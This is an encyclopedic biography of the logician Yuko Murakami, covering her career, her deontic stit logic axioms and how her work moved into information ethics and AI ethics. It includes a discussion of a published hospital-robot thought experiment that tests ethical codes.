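# Yuko Murakami (村上祐子), logician and AI ethicist

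## Education, university posts and teaching

Yuko Murakami (村上祐子) is a philosopher and logician, and a professor in the Graduate School of Artificial Intelligence and Science at Rikkyo University in Tokyo. Murakami's early speciality was deontic logic, the formal study of reasoning about what is obligatory, permitted or forbidden. Much of Murakami's later work is in information ethics, the study of moral questions raised by computing and data, such as privacy. The field was already established in Japan before the current interest in AI. Murakami now teaches AI students about the ethical, legal and social issues (ELSI) that a technology raises.

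Murakami first approached AI through logic, which was once a main tool of AI research. In November 2021 Murakami and the statistician Kazunori Yamaguchi (山口和範) spoke at a Rikkyo symposium on data science teaching, and they and colleagues published the record as *データサイエンス教育の現状と展望*. Murakami described a training in the mathematics behind expert systems, programs that deduce conclusions from stored rules, and contrasted it with data science, which reasons inductively from statistics. Rikkyo University's staff list, *略歴等* (2026), gives Murakami's research aims as a deductive account of how the concepts of agent and action behave and an attempt to join deductive and inductive reasoning. These concepts also matter in AI ethics, because deciding who should have prevented a harm involving a machine requires a view of who acted.

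Searches for Murakami's publications can turn up other people's work. Another Yuko Murakami, who writes the name with the same characters, works on information ethics and data science teaching at Hiroshima University. That researcher has a separate page, NII's *Murakami Yuko* for researcher number 40905387, in KAKEN, the National Institute of Informatics (NII) public database of Japan's national research grants. The Rikkyo professor's page, NII's *Murakami Yuko* for number 80435502, also lists a translation and several papers by Masayuki Murakami (村上正行), apparently because both contributed to one large education grant. It lists one 2013 textbook five times. PhilPeople's *Yuko Murakami*, a profile in an online directory of philosophers, includes a 2004 paper on magnetism from the *Philosophical Magazine*, which is a physics journal despite its name.

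### Tokyo, Indiana and Tohoku

Murakami, who reports being unable to solve the problems in a science entrance exam, entered university on the humanities side but still took linear algebra. *Murakami*, a 2014 speaker's biography from the University of Alberta, lists a bachelor's and a master's degree in the history and philosophy of science from the University of Tokyo, and a doctorate in philosophy from Indiana University. Murakami went to the United States on a Fulbright scholarship and in 2005 completed a dissertation on the logic of what an agent ought to do.

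Murakami studied in Indiana's interdisciplinary logic programme. According to the 2021 talk recorded by 山口 and colleagues, the programme later became the core of Indiana's School of Informatics, which began small, with staff from across the university, and now has a large building. Murakami dated the return to Japan to more than twenty years before the talk. The dissertation is dated 2005, so either Murakami returned before finishing it or the figure is a loose count from the student years.

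Murakami had moved to the National Institute of Informatics by March 2007. That month, Murakami spoke in a session on obligation and rationality at an international workshop in Sapporo on the philosophy and ethics of social reality.

Murakami then moved to Tohoku University. NII lists Murakami as an associate professor in the Graduate School of Science from 2009 and in Arts and Letters from 2013 to 2017. Both jobs involved running international exchange. In *国際交流室*, a 2015 self-evaluation of the Arts and Letters exchange office, the university credits Murakami with a large part in setting up a support room for foreign students and overhauling how the faculty received them. The faculty took one such student a year from 2011 to 2013, then seven in 2014 and eight in 2015. It is hard to tell how much of the rise was due to Murakami, since the office had a second member and the whole university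 was pushing to become more international.

Murakami taught classes in English for Japanese and foreign students together, as well as an advanced logic course at Kyoto University in fiscal 2013. Murakami also taught science communication part-time in Rikkyo's College of Science from fiscal 2011 to 2013, before taking up a full post at Rikkyo.

### The Rikkyo graduate school

In 2018 Murakami joined Rikkyo's College of Science as a specially appointed professor, teaching courses on careers in science and on science and ethics. April 2020 is a better date than 2019 for the start of Murakami's professorship in the Graduate School of Artificial Intelligence and Science, because the school opened that month and Murakami's own account goes from the College of Science in 2018 to the school's founding. NII lists the affiliation from 2019. The Japanese version of its record labels the years as fiscal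 years, but fiscal 2019 ended on 31 March 2020, before the school opened. Most likely, KAKEN takes affiliations from grant records, and somebody completed or updated the 2019 paperwork after Murakami had moved.

Rikkyo University (2019) had announced the school the previous July as Japan's first graduate school specialising in AI, with 63 students, nine professors and a specialist in AI ethics on its staff. It offered only a master's degree at first, with a doctoral course to follow in 2022. According to Rikkyo University's *Graduate School of Artificial Intelligence and Science*, most classes take place on weekday evenings and Saturdays so that working people can attend, and every master's student must take a course on the ELSI of AI. Applicants may come from any undergraduate subject.

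Rikkyo has no engineering faculty, and people often asked Murakami why it should open an AI school. Indiana had none either, and Murakami told the 2021 symposium that its example had been a source of moral support. Murakami also found an answer in the university's archive. When Rikkyo founded its College of Science in 1949, it had no room for large apparatus, so it chose fields that needed little space, including Murakami's own field, mathematical philosophy. Murakami suggested replying that Rikkyo has been doing this all along. This is a generous reading of the history, since mathematical logic lies behind the rule-based AI of expert systems, whereas the new school's courses centre on machine learning.

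Murakami holds a joint post in the education department of the College of Arts and teaches two courses in the AI school. The main one is "Ethics of Advanced Science and Technology", which Murakami described as the feature that most distinguishes the school from Japan's other new data science graduate schools. Some students arrive hoping for a compliance checklist that will keep them safe, and Murakami rejects that idea at the start of the first class. The course covers the usual rules against fabricating, falsifying and plagiarising research, but students have to work out why the rules exist. Murakami holds that they protect the independence of science. Most of the course is spent on philosophy of science and basic ethics. Students discuss the trolley problem, in which someone must choose whether to divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of several, and ask whether it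 has any proper connection with AI. Murakami thinks undergraduates should learn what the provider of a product is responsible for, while graduate students, who are closer to being managers, should leave able to draft guidelines and in-house rules.

"Philosophy of Artificial Intelligence" is closer to Murakami's training. Its texts include a book by the logician Kazushige Terui (照井一成) on whether computers can become mathematicians, and *Homotopy Type Theory*, a demanding work on the foundations of mathematics that Murakami admitted is not very popular with the students.

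Some of Murakami's teaching is for people who will never build an AI system. Murakami's course in Rikkyo's programme for the over-fifties uses the film *Nomadland* to discuss how warehouse robots let older people do picking work that used to exhaust healthy younger adults, because a robot brings the shelf and a light marks the item. Murakami also teaches an AI and data science literacy series for the Open University of Japan that assumes only first-year high-school mathematics. At the symposium Murakami compared these levels of teaching to different kinds of training for people who work with or drive cars: an engineering faculty trains mechanics and designers, the literacy series is a driving school, and the AI graduate school prepares people for the licence a taxi driver needs.

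### Teaching logic

By 2010, Murakami had been working for a decade on how to teach reasoning to people with gaps in their mathematics. In *哲学教育の一環としての論理学教育の充実に向けて* ("Towards better logic teaching as part of philosophical education") (村上 2010), Murakami, then a councillor of the Philosophy of Science Society Japan, asked the society to adopt a shared logic curriculum for philosophers.

The case for the proposal was mostly practical. Japanese philosophy students who needed serious logic, for example for the philosophy of language or of mathematics, learned it in unofficial seminars and by sitting in on courses elsewhere, and taught themselves the mathematics. No single department could fix this, because even those that employed logicians had only one or two, too few to run every course every year, and money for part-time lecturers was likely to shrink. So Murakami wanted the society to provide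 the teaching that universities could not. Philosophers in other fields also needed logic, partly for their own arguments and partly because they would have to teach critical thinking to earn a living. Jobs were another stated reason for making logic compulsory, since this would help to show that philosophers can offer useful classes.

Murakami sketched seven courses of fifteen lectures each.

| Course | Needed beforehand | What students learn |
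|---|---|---|
| Critical thinking | General reading ability | Finding arguments in ordinary prose, supplying unstated premises, judging how strong an argument is |
| Elementary I | Critical thinking, preferably | Putting arguments into symbols and testing whether they are valid |
| Elementary II | Critical thinking, preferably | The content of Elementary I, plus the proof that every valid argument has a formal derivation (completeness) |
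| Intermediate I | Elementary II | Turing machines, and the proof that formal arithmetic leaves some statements undecided (incompleteness) |
| Intermediate II | Elementary II | Proof theory, the study of derivations as mathematical objects |
| Intermediate III | Elementary II | Non-classical logics and their uses in philosophy |
| Remedial mathematics | Second-year high-school mathematics | An outline of first-year university mathematics |

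Undergraduates in fields that make little use of logic would need only critical thinking or Elementary I. At graduate level they would need one intermediate course and training in how to teach critical thinking. This conflicts with the proposal's own principle that no student should take a course without the groundwork for it, because every intermediate course presupposes Elementary II, which the undergraduate minimum leaves out. Students in logic-heavy fields would take Elementary II and the remedial mathematics as undergraduates, and all three intermediate courses by the end of graduate school.

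Murakami looked to the United States for evidence that such requirements are workable, since nobody had surveyed Japan in full. The logician Richard Zach had written to fifty leading American departments in 2004, and 37 replied. On average they had 3.83 teachers in logic-related fields and ran 4.81 regular courses. Twenty-one required graduate students to study logic as far as completeness. Murakami was working in 2009 from web pages with some dead links, and some of the figures are inconsistent. Murakami writes that only at Arizona could a philosophy major graduate without logic, but the same summary lists nine departments that required informal logic for undergraduates and eighteen that required formal logic, which is at most 27 of the 37. The graduate figure, which is the relevant one for the proposal, does support the claim that American departments expected more logic training than Japanese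 students could reliably get.

At Tohoku, Murakami also tried teaching with a board game. Tohoku University lists two talks from 2014 on using Go, in which players place black and white stones on a grid, to teach first-order logic, the logic of "all" and "some". A Go magazine reported that January on the lectures, which used a miniature form of the game on a four-by-four board. A board might help students see how the order of "every" and "there is" changes a statement's meaning. For example, they can set up a position where "for every black stone there is an empty point next to it" is true but "there is an empty point that is next to every black stone" is false. The university's list includes no comparison of students who learned with and without the game.

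Murakami edited *科学技術をよく考える* ("Thinking Carefully about Science and Technology"), published in 2013, with Tetsuji Iseda, Kazuhisa Todayama and Masashi Shirabe. The 306-page book of exercises is a textbook for critical thinking, the entry course of the 2010 plan. It came out of a project under Iseda at Kyoto University that combined critical thinking with the social study of science. Its premise is that people can practise argument skills on questions about science and technology, where citizens may need them. Murakami's translation of the second half of Raymond Smullyan's logic textbook *Logical Labyrinths* was published in 2014, and a joint translation of the second half of Andrew Hodges's biography of Alan Turing followed in 2015.

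In the 2014 handbook chapter, Murakami and Manabu Sumida discuss how Japanese education came to treat the history and philosophy of science as it does. According to the abstract on PhilPeople, they trace this to the founding of Japan's universities in the late nineteenth century, when the country was reacting against Western imperialism and wanted scientists and engineers with practical skills. They argue that higher education in science and engineering still emphasizes practical skills, and that university entrance exams lead schools to do the same.

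At the 2021 symposium, a colleague asked whether applicants to humanities courses should have to take an entrance exam in mathematics. Murakami thought a compulsory exam made little sense for a private university that admits students by so many routes. Murakami would rather have universities map out which courses depend on which, and let students learn the mathematics after a project has shown them how they could have used it.

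## A logic of what an agent ought to do

Murakami (2004) wrote *Utilitarian Deontic Logic* for the Advances in Modal Logic conference in Manchester in September 2004. Murakami gave the American philosopher John Horty's account of duty a simpler model and a set of axioms, and concluded that the account suffers from the same paradoxes as the older theory. Some bibliographies date the paper to 2005 because Schmidt, Pratt-Hartmann and colleagues (2005) published the proceedings that year as *Advances in Modal Logic, Volume 5*. Murakami's 2005 dissertation, *Modal Logic of Partitions*, developed the logic behind a possible remedy for the paradoxes.

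### Ideal worlds and Ross's paradox

Standard deontic logic treats duty as a kind of necessity. A sentence is necessary if it holds in every possible world, meaning every complete way things could be. It is obligatory if it holds in every ideal world, where people meet all their obligations. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontic Logic* (2006) gives three principles that the system adds to ordinary propositional logic. With Op for "it is obligatory that p", they are:

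- O(p → q) → (Op → Oq). If it is obligatory that p implies q, and p is obligatory, then so is q.
- Op → ¬O¬p. Nothing is obligatory if its opposite is.
- If p is a theorem of the logic, so is Op.

Ross's paradox, which Alf Ross published in 1941, follows from the first and third principles alone. It is a truth of logic that if you post a letter, you post it or burn it. By the third principle, this conditional is obligatory, so by the first, if you ought to post the letter, you ought to post it or burn it. In terms of worlds, if you post the letter in every ideal world, then in every ideal world you post it or burn it.

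A defender can reply that this does not permit burning the letter, since burning it still breaks the original duty. But it is still odd that burning it also fulfills a duty. The same problem affects every monotonic deontic logic, meaning one in which a duty to bring about p implies a duty to bring about q whenever p logically implies q.

### Choices, values and dominance

Stit ("sees to it that") logic, which Nuel Belnap and Michael Perloff developed, starts from choices instead of ideal worlds. Lyon and van Berkel (2024), in *Proof Theory and Decision Procedures for Deontic STIT Logics*, give the example of someone who decides to go to a concert. Friends may or may not come along, but the decision rules out every outcome in which that person stays at home. A choice is therefore a set of possible outcomes, and an agent's choices divide all the outcomes into non-overlapping sets, called a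 partition. An agent sees to it that p if p holds in every outcome in the chosen set.

To add an account of which choice is right, Horty (1996), in *Agency and obligation*, borrowed the idea of dominance from decision theory, the study of choice under uncertainty. In his account, outcomes have values, and an agent's duties depend on which choices do best whatever other agents do. Horty argued that this was better than reading "A ought to do this" as "it ought to be that A does this".

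Murakami's simplified version of Horty's theory leaves out branching time, in which many possible histories run through each moment. In *Utilitarian Deontic Logic and a Sequel* (2007), Murakami described the model to the Sapporo workshop as a set of possible worlds, with one partition of the set for each agent and one real number for each world as its value. These values are the same for everyone, unlike payoffs in game theory, where each player has their own. Lyon and van Berkel explain that such a model is enough because the basic language cannot compare one moment with another.

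The partitions must also satisfy independence of agents. If you pick one choice for each agent, at least one world must belong to all the choices you picked, so no agent can prevent another from making an available choice. Murakami illustrated a failure of this condition with two "personae" who jointly decide between a logic job in the United Kingdom and a non-logic job in Japan. With the non-logic option removed, going to the UK dominates going to Japan, but some combinations of choices then contain no world.

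In 2019 van Berkel and Lyon, in *A Neutral Temporal Deontic STIT Logic*, restated Horty's definitions for models of this kind:

- A state, for a given agent, is one combination of choices by all the other agents.
- One set of worlds is at least as good as another if every world in the first has at least as high a value as every world in the second.
- One choice weakly dominates another if, in every state, its worlds are at least as good as the other's. It strictly dominates the other if the reverse is not also true.
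- An agent ought to see to it that p if every choice that fails to guarantee p has a strictly better rival of a certain kind. The rival must strictly dominate it and guarantee p, and so must guarantee p every choice that weakly dominates the rival.

Murakami used an example with two agents, A and B, in which neither of A's choices dominates the other, but B's choice b2 dominates b1. The following values produce that pattern.

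| | B chooses b1 | B chooses b2 |
|---|---|---|
| A chooses a1 | 1 | 3 |
| A chooses a2 | 0 | 4 |

A does better with a1 if B chooses b1 (1 against 0), but with a2 if B chooses b2 (4 against 3). B does better with b2 whichever A chooses (3 against 1 with a1, 4 against 0 with a2), so B ought to see to whatever b2 guarantees. A's only duties are the trivial ones to bring about what will be true anyway.

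An ideal-world theory gives a different answer. If only the best world is ideal, A ought to choose a2, because that world lies in a2. But a2 also risks the worst result, and A cannot control what B does. Dominance gives a more cautious answer, perhaps too cautious. A has no duty to choose a2, even though B ought to choose b2, which would make a2 the better choice for A.

The last clause of the definition of "ought" matters when there is no best choice. In another of Murakami's examples, a single agent picks a natural number, and the value of each choice is the number picked. The agent ought to pick a number greater than 2, because 3 is better than 0, 1 and 2, and every choice at least as good as 3 is also greater than 2. But the agent has no duty to pick an even number, because although 4 is better than 3, the next number, 5, is better still and is odd. The reasoning for 2 also applies to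 larger numbers, so the agent ought to pick a number over 100, over 1,000 and so on. The agent can fulfil any one of these duties, but no choice fulfils them all.

A simpler definition would make duty whatever all the best choices have in common. It would fail here because there are no best choices, so every sentence would count as a duty, including both "even" and "odd". *A Logic of Objective and Subjective Oughts* (Ramírez Abarca and Broersen, 2019) uses a definition of that kind, but only for agents with finitely many choices.

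### The axioms and the two-value result

□p means that p is settled, or true whatever anyone chooses, and ◇p means that p is possible. Sᵢp means that agent i sees to it that p, and Oᵢp means that agent i ought to see to it that p. Murakami restricted the ought operator to sentences about an agent's action, reasoning that duty makes sense only in connection with action. The table gives the axioms as van Berkel and Lyon adopted them, but omits those they added for time and for groups.

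| Subject | Symbols | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Settled truths | □(p → q) → (□p → □q); □p → p; ◇p → □◇p | Settled truths obey the usual laws of necessity, known as S5 |
| Action | Sᵢ(p → q) → (Sᵢp → Sᵢq); Sᵢp → p; ¬Sᵢp → Sᵢ¬Sᵢp | Seeing to it that something is so obeys the same laws |
| Independence, for two agents | (◇S₁p ∧ ◇S₂q) → ◇(S₁p ∧ S₂q) | If each agent can secure a result, they can do so together |
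| Combining duties | Oᵢ(p → q) → (Oᵢp → Oᵢq) | The first principle of standard deontic logic, for one agent |
| Trivial duties | □p → (Sᵢp ∧ Oᵢp) | Every agent sees to, and ought to see to, whatever is settled |
| Ability | Oᵢp → ◇Sᵢp | An agent who ought to secure something has a choice that does so |
| Fixed duties | ◇Oᵢp → □Oᵢp | An agent's duties do not depend on which choice the agent makes |
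| Inherited duties | □(Sᵢp → Sᵢq) → (Oᵢp → Oᵢq) | If every choice that secures p also secures q, a duty to secure p brings a duty to secure q |

Proofs use two rules: from p and p → q, infer q; and if p is a theorem, so is □p. Murakami's version needs one more axiom because its language can express that two names refer to the same agent.

Murakami proved that the axioms are complete, meaning that every sentence true in all the models can be derived from them. She did this by showing how to build, for any sentence that cannot be derived, a finite model in which it is false. This also makes the logic decidable, so a mechanical procedure can determine whether any given sentence is a theorem. One such procedure searches through proofs and finite models in turn and eventually finds either a proof of the sentence or a model in which it is false, though this may take a very long time. Lyon and van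 Berkel cite earlier work showing that for several agents, even stit logic without duties is NEXPTIME-complete, which means that the time needed can grow exponentially with the length of the sentence.

The proof also showed that every consistent sentence has a finite model in which the only values are 0 and 1. Horty had used real numbers so that the theory could represent second-best and third-best possibilities, but no sentence of this language can express that a model has more than two grades of value. In the example of A and B, if 3 and 4 are replaced with 1, and the original 1 with 0, B's choice b2 still dominates b1 and neither of A's choices strictly dominates the other, so both agents have the same duties as before. But A's choices are now equally good in every state, whereas before each was better in one state. The language cannot express this difference between a tie and a conflict.

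According to Murakami, the same axioms hold if each agent has a separate set of values. However, the construction of the finite models depends on independence of agents.

### Why the paradoxes return

Murakami's main criticism was that the dominance operator is normal, meaning it obeys the first and third principles of standard deontic logic. Ross's paradox therefore returns. Every choice that guarantees posting the letter also guarantees posting or burning it, so by the axiom on inherited duties, an agent who ought to post the letter also ought to post or burn it.

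Horty had already shown in 1996 that the operator is normal. Murakami added the judgement that this leaves no essential difference from standard deontic logic. That is fair with regard to the paradoxes, but it understates the effect of dominance, since the two theories can give an agent different duties in the same situation, as they do for A. Murakami also thought the S5 laws too simple for action. They imply that anyone who does not see to something thereby sees to it that they do not, which makes every omission an act.

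The 2004 paper recommended looking at non-monotonic operators for action. Stit theorists had one, under which an agent sees to it that p only if p holds throughout the chosen set and could have been false. Murakami summed up the idea as "Choice+free will". This operator is not monotonic, because an agent can see to it that the letter is in the post, but not that it is either in the post or not, since that could not have been false.

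By 2007 Murakami had concluded that this was not enough, because a stronger form of Ross's paradox appears once one adds the natural assumption that ought implies ability, or that commands can be carried out. The argument seems to go as follows. Suppose the agent can only post the letter or burn it. Then "post or burn the letter" cannot fail, so nobody can see to it in the stronger sense, and Ross's inference is blocked. But if the agent can carry out the command to post or burn the letter, there must be a third option, such as leaving it in a drawer. "Post or burn the letter" can then fail, so the duty to post the letter again implies a duty to post it or burn it. The non-monotonic operator therefore avoids the paradox only in the unusual case where there is no third option.

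The argument depends on what "ability" means. The 2004 logic already has an ability axiom, but it is weak enough to allow duties that nobody could fail to meet. *The Varieties of Ought-Implies-Can and Deontic STIT Logic* (van Berkel and Lyon 2026), written for a 2020 conference, distinguishes ten readings of "ought implies can". One of the weakest requires only that the result be possible, which would allow a duty to bring about an eclipse of the moon. The most demanding requires that the agent be able both to secure the result and to prevent it. Van Berkel and Lyon also compare sixteen logics of duty and choice. Horty and Murakami's is the strongest, since it proves everything the others prove. But to get the readings on which an agent must be able to fail, van Berkel and Lyon have to define a separate kind of obligation that includes this requirement.

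Murakami's remedy was to require the command to match the choice exactly. The usual account requires only that p hold in every world in the chosen set and fail somewhere else, while Murakami's requires p to hold in exactly the worlds in the chosen set. Suppose the agent can post a letter, burn it or leave it in a drawer. "Post the letter" matches one of these choices exactly, but "post or burn the letter" covers two and matches neither, so no duty to post or burn it follows.

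This blocks Ross's inference, but it makes duty depend on how finely one divides up an agent's choices. Suppose the agent can send the letter first class or second class, and these count as separate choices. Then "post the letter" also covers two choices and matches neither, so the remedy removes the original duty as well as the unwanted one. Ordinary duties usually leave such details open, so the remedy needs some account of which differences between actions make them separate choices.

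The 2005 dissertation showed that the logic of such exact matches also has a complete set of axioms and is decidable. Murakami expected it to be useful in game theory and the study of assertion, and suggested comparing it with logics for reasoning about computer programs. Murakami also said the proposal still needed philosophical work on the nature of possible worlds, how information relates to action, and moral theory.

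### Time, proof and knowledge

Several later papers build on the 2004 axioms (Manchester proceedings, pp. 211–230). van Berkel and Lyon combined them with Emiliano Lorini's logic of time. Instead of assigning values to worlds, their models mark certain worlds as ideal for each agent and require that no choice contain both ideal and non-ideal worlds. They proved that the same axioms are complete for these models and for models with values.

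Time affects the two-value result. Suppose each complete history has a fixed value of either 0 or 1. Once all the histories still open have the same value, every choice is equally good and an agent has only trivial duties. The set of open histories never grows, so no agent can have a nontrivial duty again. This is a problem for contrary-to-duty obligations, such as a duty to apologise for not posting a letter, which arise when someone has broken an earlier duty.

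van Berkel and Lyon worked through the case of two agents who each have two choices and a duty to bring about the same avoidable result. Only three patterns of values are possible. In one, later duties are possible only if both agents break their duty; in another, only if both fulfil it; and in the third, only if exactly one does. None of these is acceptable, because in each there are cases where someone breaks a duty and can have no later duty to make amends. Real-number values can avoid the problem. So can two values that apply only at a single moment, although these have difficulties of their own. Two values are therefore enough for Murakami's language, which cannot describe change over time, but a theory of duties that follow from earlier failures needs something richer.

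van Berkel and Lyon left open whether their logic with time is decidable. Rong and Ding (2025), in *A discrete-time temporal deontic STIT logic based on interpreted systems*, proved completeness and decidability for a different one, in which time moves in steps. They use it to analyse legal ideas such as a duty that persists until someone fulfils it.

Murakami's proof of decidability shows that a yes-or-no answer always exists, but such an answer includes no reasons. Lyon and van Berkel wrote the first procedure that decides these logics by searching for a proof. It returns either the proof or a model in which the sentence fails. A robot-ethics group had earlier run Horty's logic on a theorem prover, but with no guarantee that a search would end. Lyon and van Berkel's proof rules come from Lyon's doctoral thesis, *Refining Labelled Systems for Modal and Constructive Logics with Applications*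 (2021), where Lyon describes its logics of duty as closely related to Murakami's. The procedure can work out what duties an agent has, whether a planned choice complies with them, and whether the agent can still fulfil them all together.

Their main example is two cyclists, Jade and Kai, riding towards each other on a British road. They pass safely if both keep left or both keep right, and collide otherwise. The law obliges each to keep left, so the model marks those choices as ideal. Values assigned to the outcomes can produce the same duties, but they have to be strange. For keeping left to dominate keeping right, it must be at least as good for Jade even when Kai keeps right, so a collision must be worth at least as much as passing safely on the right. The proof shows that models with and without values obey the same axioms, but not that the values plausibly measure how good the outcomes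 are.

Another line of work adds agents' knowledge to the logic. Ramírez Abarca and Broersen, who credit Murakami with the axioms for Horty's logic, discuss three of Horty's puzzles about a hidden coin. In the first, a correct bet on heads or tails pays €10, a wrong one pays nothing, and not betting pays €5. Whichever way up the coin is, the correct bet is the best choice, so the agent ought to gamble and can know this without seeing the coin. In the second, not betting also pays €10. Not betting is clearly the sensible choice, but under the logic the agent has no duty to make it, because the correct bet is just as good. In the third, only a correct bet pays anything, so the agent knows that it ought to win but has no way of knowingly doing so.

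Ramírez Abarca and Broersen respond by distinguishing two kinds of duty. An agent's objective duties are those in Horty's theory. Its subjective duties come from comparing choices across all the situations that the agent cannot tell apart. On this account, the agent has no subjective duty to gamble in the first puzzle and has a subjective duty not to gamble in the second. They also require that an agent be able to fulfil its subjective duties knowingly, so the third puzzle cannot arise for subjective duties.

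## How the work moved from logic to AI ethics

Murakami came to AI ethics through two lines of work. Murakami's work on the logic of what an agent ought to do was taken up by robot researchers in the United States soon after it was published, and in Japan Murakami joined projects on privacy and information ethics. From 2015, Murakami led a grant project that combined the two, on responsibility and the "singularity", a predicted point at which machines overtake human intelligence. Grant records and publications show the order of these events, but not why Murakami changed subject.

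### Two robots in a hospital

In *Toward a General Logicist Methodology for Engineering Ethically Correct Robots* (2006), Bringsjord, Arkoudas and Bello proposed that a robot should act only when it can prove that the action is permissible under an ethical code that people have chosen and written in a deontic logic. They thought testing was not enough because a robot can pass every trial and still fail the next one, while a proof holds whenever its premises are true. Overseers could also read the reasoning in ordinary English. If the software could not determine whether an action was permissible, the robot would stop and wait for people to decide.

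The three worked at Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute in New York State. In 2005 they had reported encoding Horty's logic in a theorem prover, a program that searches for proofs. In the 2006 paper they called the logic MADL, after Murakami's axioms, and worked through an example set in an intensive care unit in 2020. Robot R1 looks after a patient on life support who is likely to recover. Robot R2 looks after a patient in fair condition but extreme pain, whose medicine is very expensive. R1 could end the first patient's life support without authorisation, to provide organs for five people who will otherwise soon die. R2 could delay the second patient's medicine to save the hospital money. Bringsjord and colleagues ranked the four possible outcomes with plus and minus signs.

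| | R2 gives the medicine on time | R2 delays the medicine |
|---|---|---|
| R1 keeps life support on | Best (+!!) | Bad (−) |
| R1 ends life support | Very bad (−!) | Worst (−!!) |

Of the four candidate codes, J is a harsh utilitarian code for R1 and O is a common-sense code for R2. J\* and O\* extend them to both robots. The prover checks whether the best outcome follows from each code.

| Code | Duties | Outcomes possible if the robots comply | Does the best outcome follow? |
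|---|---|---|---|
| J | R1 ends life support | Very bad or worst | No |
| O | R2 gives the medicine on time | Best or very bad | No |
| J\* | R1 ends life support and R2 delays the medicine | Worst | No |
| O\* | R1 keeps life support on and R2 gives the medicine on time | Best | Yes |

(The paper's English paraphrase of J\* assigns the delay to R1, but the formula assigns it to R2.) O fails for a different reason from the harsh codes. It is compatible with the best outcome, but it places no duty on R1, so it cannot guarantee that R1 will keep life support on.

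The proof also needs a premise connecting what the robots ought to do with what they do. Bringsjord and colleagues assumed that the robots meet all "stringent" obligations, meaning that if a robot ought to see to it that it ought to see to it that p, then it does see to it that p. Under Murakami's axioms, this covers all duties, not only unusual ones, because the axioms on fixed and trivial duties imply that an agent with any duty also ought to see to it that it has that duty. The premise therefore amounts to assuming that the robots always do what they ought to do, and the result for O\* follows from that in a few steps.

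The example doesn't rely on dominance, because the codes state the duties outright and the rankings are only labels. Bringsjord and colleagues deliberately avoided numbers so as not to suggest that utility must be the measure. But if one treats the ranking as a set of values, keeping life support on is better than ending it whatever R2 does, and giving the medicine on time is better than delaying it whatever R1 does. Dominance alone then gives the robots both duties in O\*, and the codes are unnecessary.

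People also supplied the ranking, which leaves out the five patients waiting for organs. Someone who counted their lives and the money saved might rank the table's worst outcome first, and the same procedure would then select J\*. So the example shows that software can check whether a code leads to an outcome people have already chosen, but not that it can work out which outcome to choose.

Bringsjord and colleagues discussed several limits of their method. People who work with robots will sometimes break their duties, and standard deontic logic handles this badly. In a puzzle due to Roderick Chisholm, a surgeon ought to operate, and if he is going to operate, he ought to tell the patient so. If he is not going to operate, he ought not to say that he will. If he then fails to operate, standard deontic logic implies that he both ought and ought not to tell the patient that he will. Bringsjord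 and colleagues were also concerned about speed, but they expected a real application to need no more than about four million formulas, which they thought provers could handle. The method also can't be used where nobody can state an ethical code in clear language, and they recommended keeping robots out of life-or-death situations of that kind.

Murakami presented the hospital case at the 2007 Sapporo workshop as "An application in AI (not mine!)" and summed up the result as the system picking a code that produces a desirable outcome.

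### Privacy and information ethics

From 2011 Murakami worked on privacy with Takushi Otani (大谷卓史) of Kibi International University. NII lists two projects led by Otani. One, from 2011 to 2013, used history and logic to study why "privacy" has several meanings and depends so much on context. The other, from 2014 to 2017, dealt with the limits of privacy and the right to autonomy.

The earlier project's keywords appear to include situation logic, which evaluates statements against limited parts of the world instead of complete possible worlds. This suits a concept like privacy, because the same disclosure can be harmless in a clinic and a serious breach in an office. In May 2013 Murakami gave a talk on using logic to describe the concept of privacy. The audience was SITE, a research group on technology, society and ethics within Japan's Institute of Electronics, Information and Communication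 Engineers. Murakami spoke there again in 2014, about action in non-monotonic logic, and later gave the group several talks on AI.

The project also produced a university textbook, *情報倫理入門* ("Introduction to Information Ethics"), in 2012. Otani edited it under Shun Tsuchiya's supervision, and Murakami was one of nine other contributors. NII credits the book both to Otani's project and to Murakami's grant for advanced logic, so Murakami was already combining logic and information ethics by then.

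The later project seems to have brought the work closer to AI, since NII's keywords for Murakami's joint research include algorithmic bias, automated profiling and responsibility for self-driving cars. Murakami was also working on questions that science alone cannot settle, contributing to a 2012 handbook on law and science in the courts and joining a project on how public discussion could shape the ethics of technology. Public agreement became an important theme in Murakami's first long discussion of AI.

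### The singularity grant

The grant began when interest in the singularity was high in Japan. Masahiko Tsukamoto (2015), introducing the magazine feature *人類とICTの未来*, described a future in which computers surpass human intelligence and then speed up science. The feature's subtitle was a question about whether this was thirty years away. The Japan Network Security Association (2015), in *シンギュラリティの最新動向*, listed a study group at the communications ministry and a television series among that year's developments.

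According to KAKEN, Murakami received ¥4.81 million for *Singularity and logic of responsibility*, a project that ran at Tohoku from April 2015 to March 2018. Takeo Tatsumi (辰己丈夫) of the Open University of Japan was co-investigator and Otani was a collaborator. KAKEN also lists joint research in fiscal 2015 with Indiana University and Rensselaer, where the hospital case came from, but does not describe it. The list of 62 outputs is misleading about the subject, because seven of the sixteen articles are Tatsumi's work on computing and school education, which Murakami did not co-write.

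In the final report Murakami rejected the "singularity argument", by which she meant the claim that AI will annihilate humanity, as immature and short of evidence. She called instead for revising the basic concepts of personality, humanity and responsibility. She added that German and European proposals to consider "e-personality", a legal status for machines, were vindicating this view. The proposals show that lawmakers had also seen a problem, but they are weak evidence that the underlying concepts need to change. Her only comment on the logic promised in the project's title was that the work was still under way.

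The talks and papers move between logic and social questions:

- In July 2015 Murakami gave SITE an overview of automated moral reasoning.
- In May 2016 Murakami spoke to philosophers about approaching AI from research on information education and information ethics.
- A June 2016 talk dealt with robot independence. Murakami argued that a robot could bear responsibility only if it had a coherent grasp of the world, including the social functions of things as well as their appearance. A camera can detect a rope across a doorway, for example, but not that it means "keep out". Murakami thought that a database of basic social structure would be the key to treating robots as agents.
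- In October 2016 Murakami distinguished strong and weak forms of the singularity, and in November asked whether AI can solve the trolley problem.
- In 2017 Murakami published a three-page paper on the semantics of a multi-layer logic of action, and gave a talk on how far such logic could help to select data and so reduce algorithmic bias.

### Responsibility when agents can be copied

Murakami's fullest statement from these years is *Symbiosis of AI and Human*, a two-page paper for the Japanese Society for Artificial Intelligence in June 2016. Murakami argued that information ethics could extend directly to AI through its work on privacy and communication, and that animal ethics could help too, because it already deals with fairness to beings that think differently from humans.

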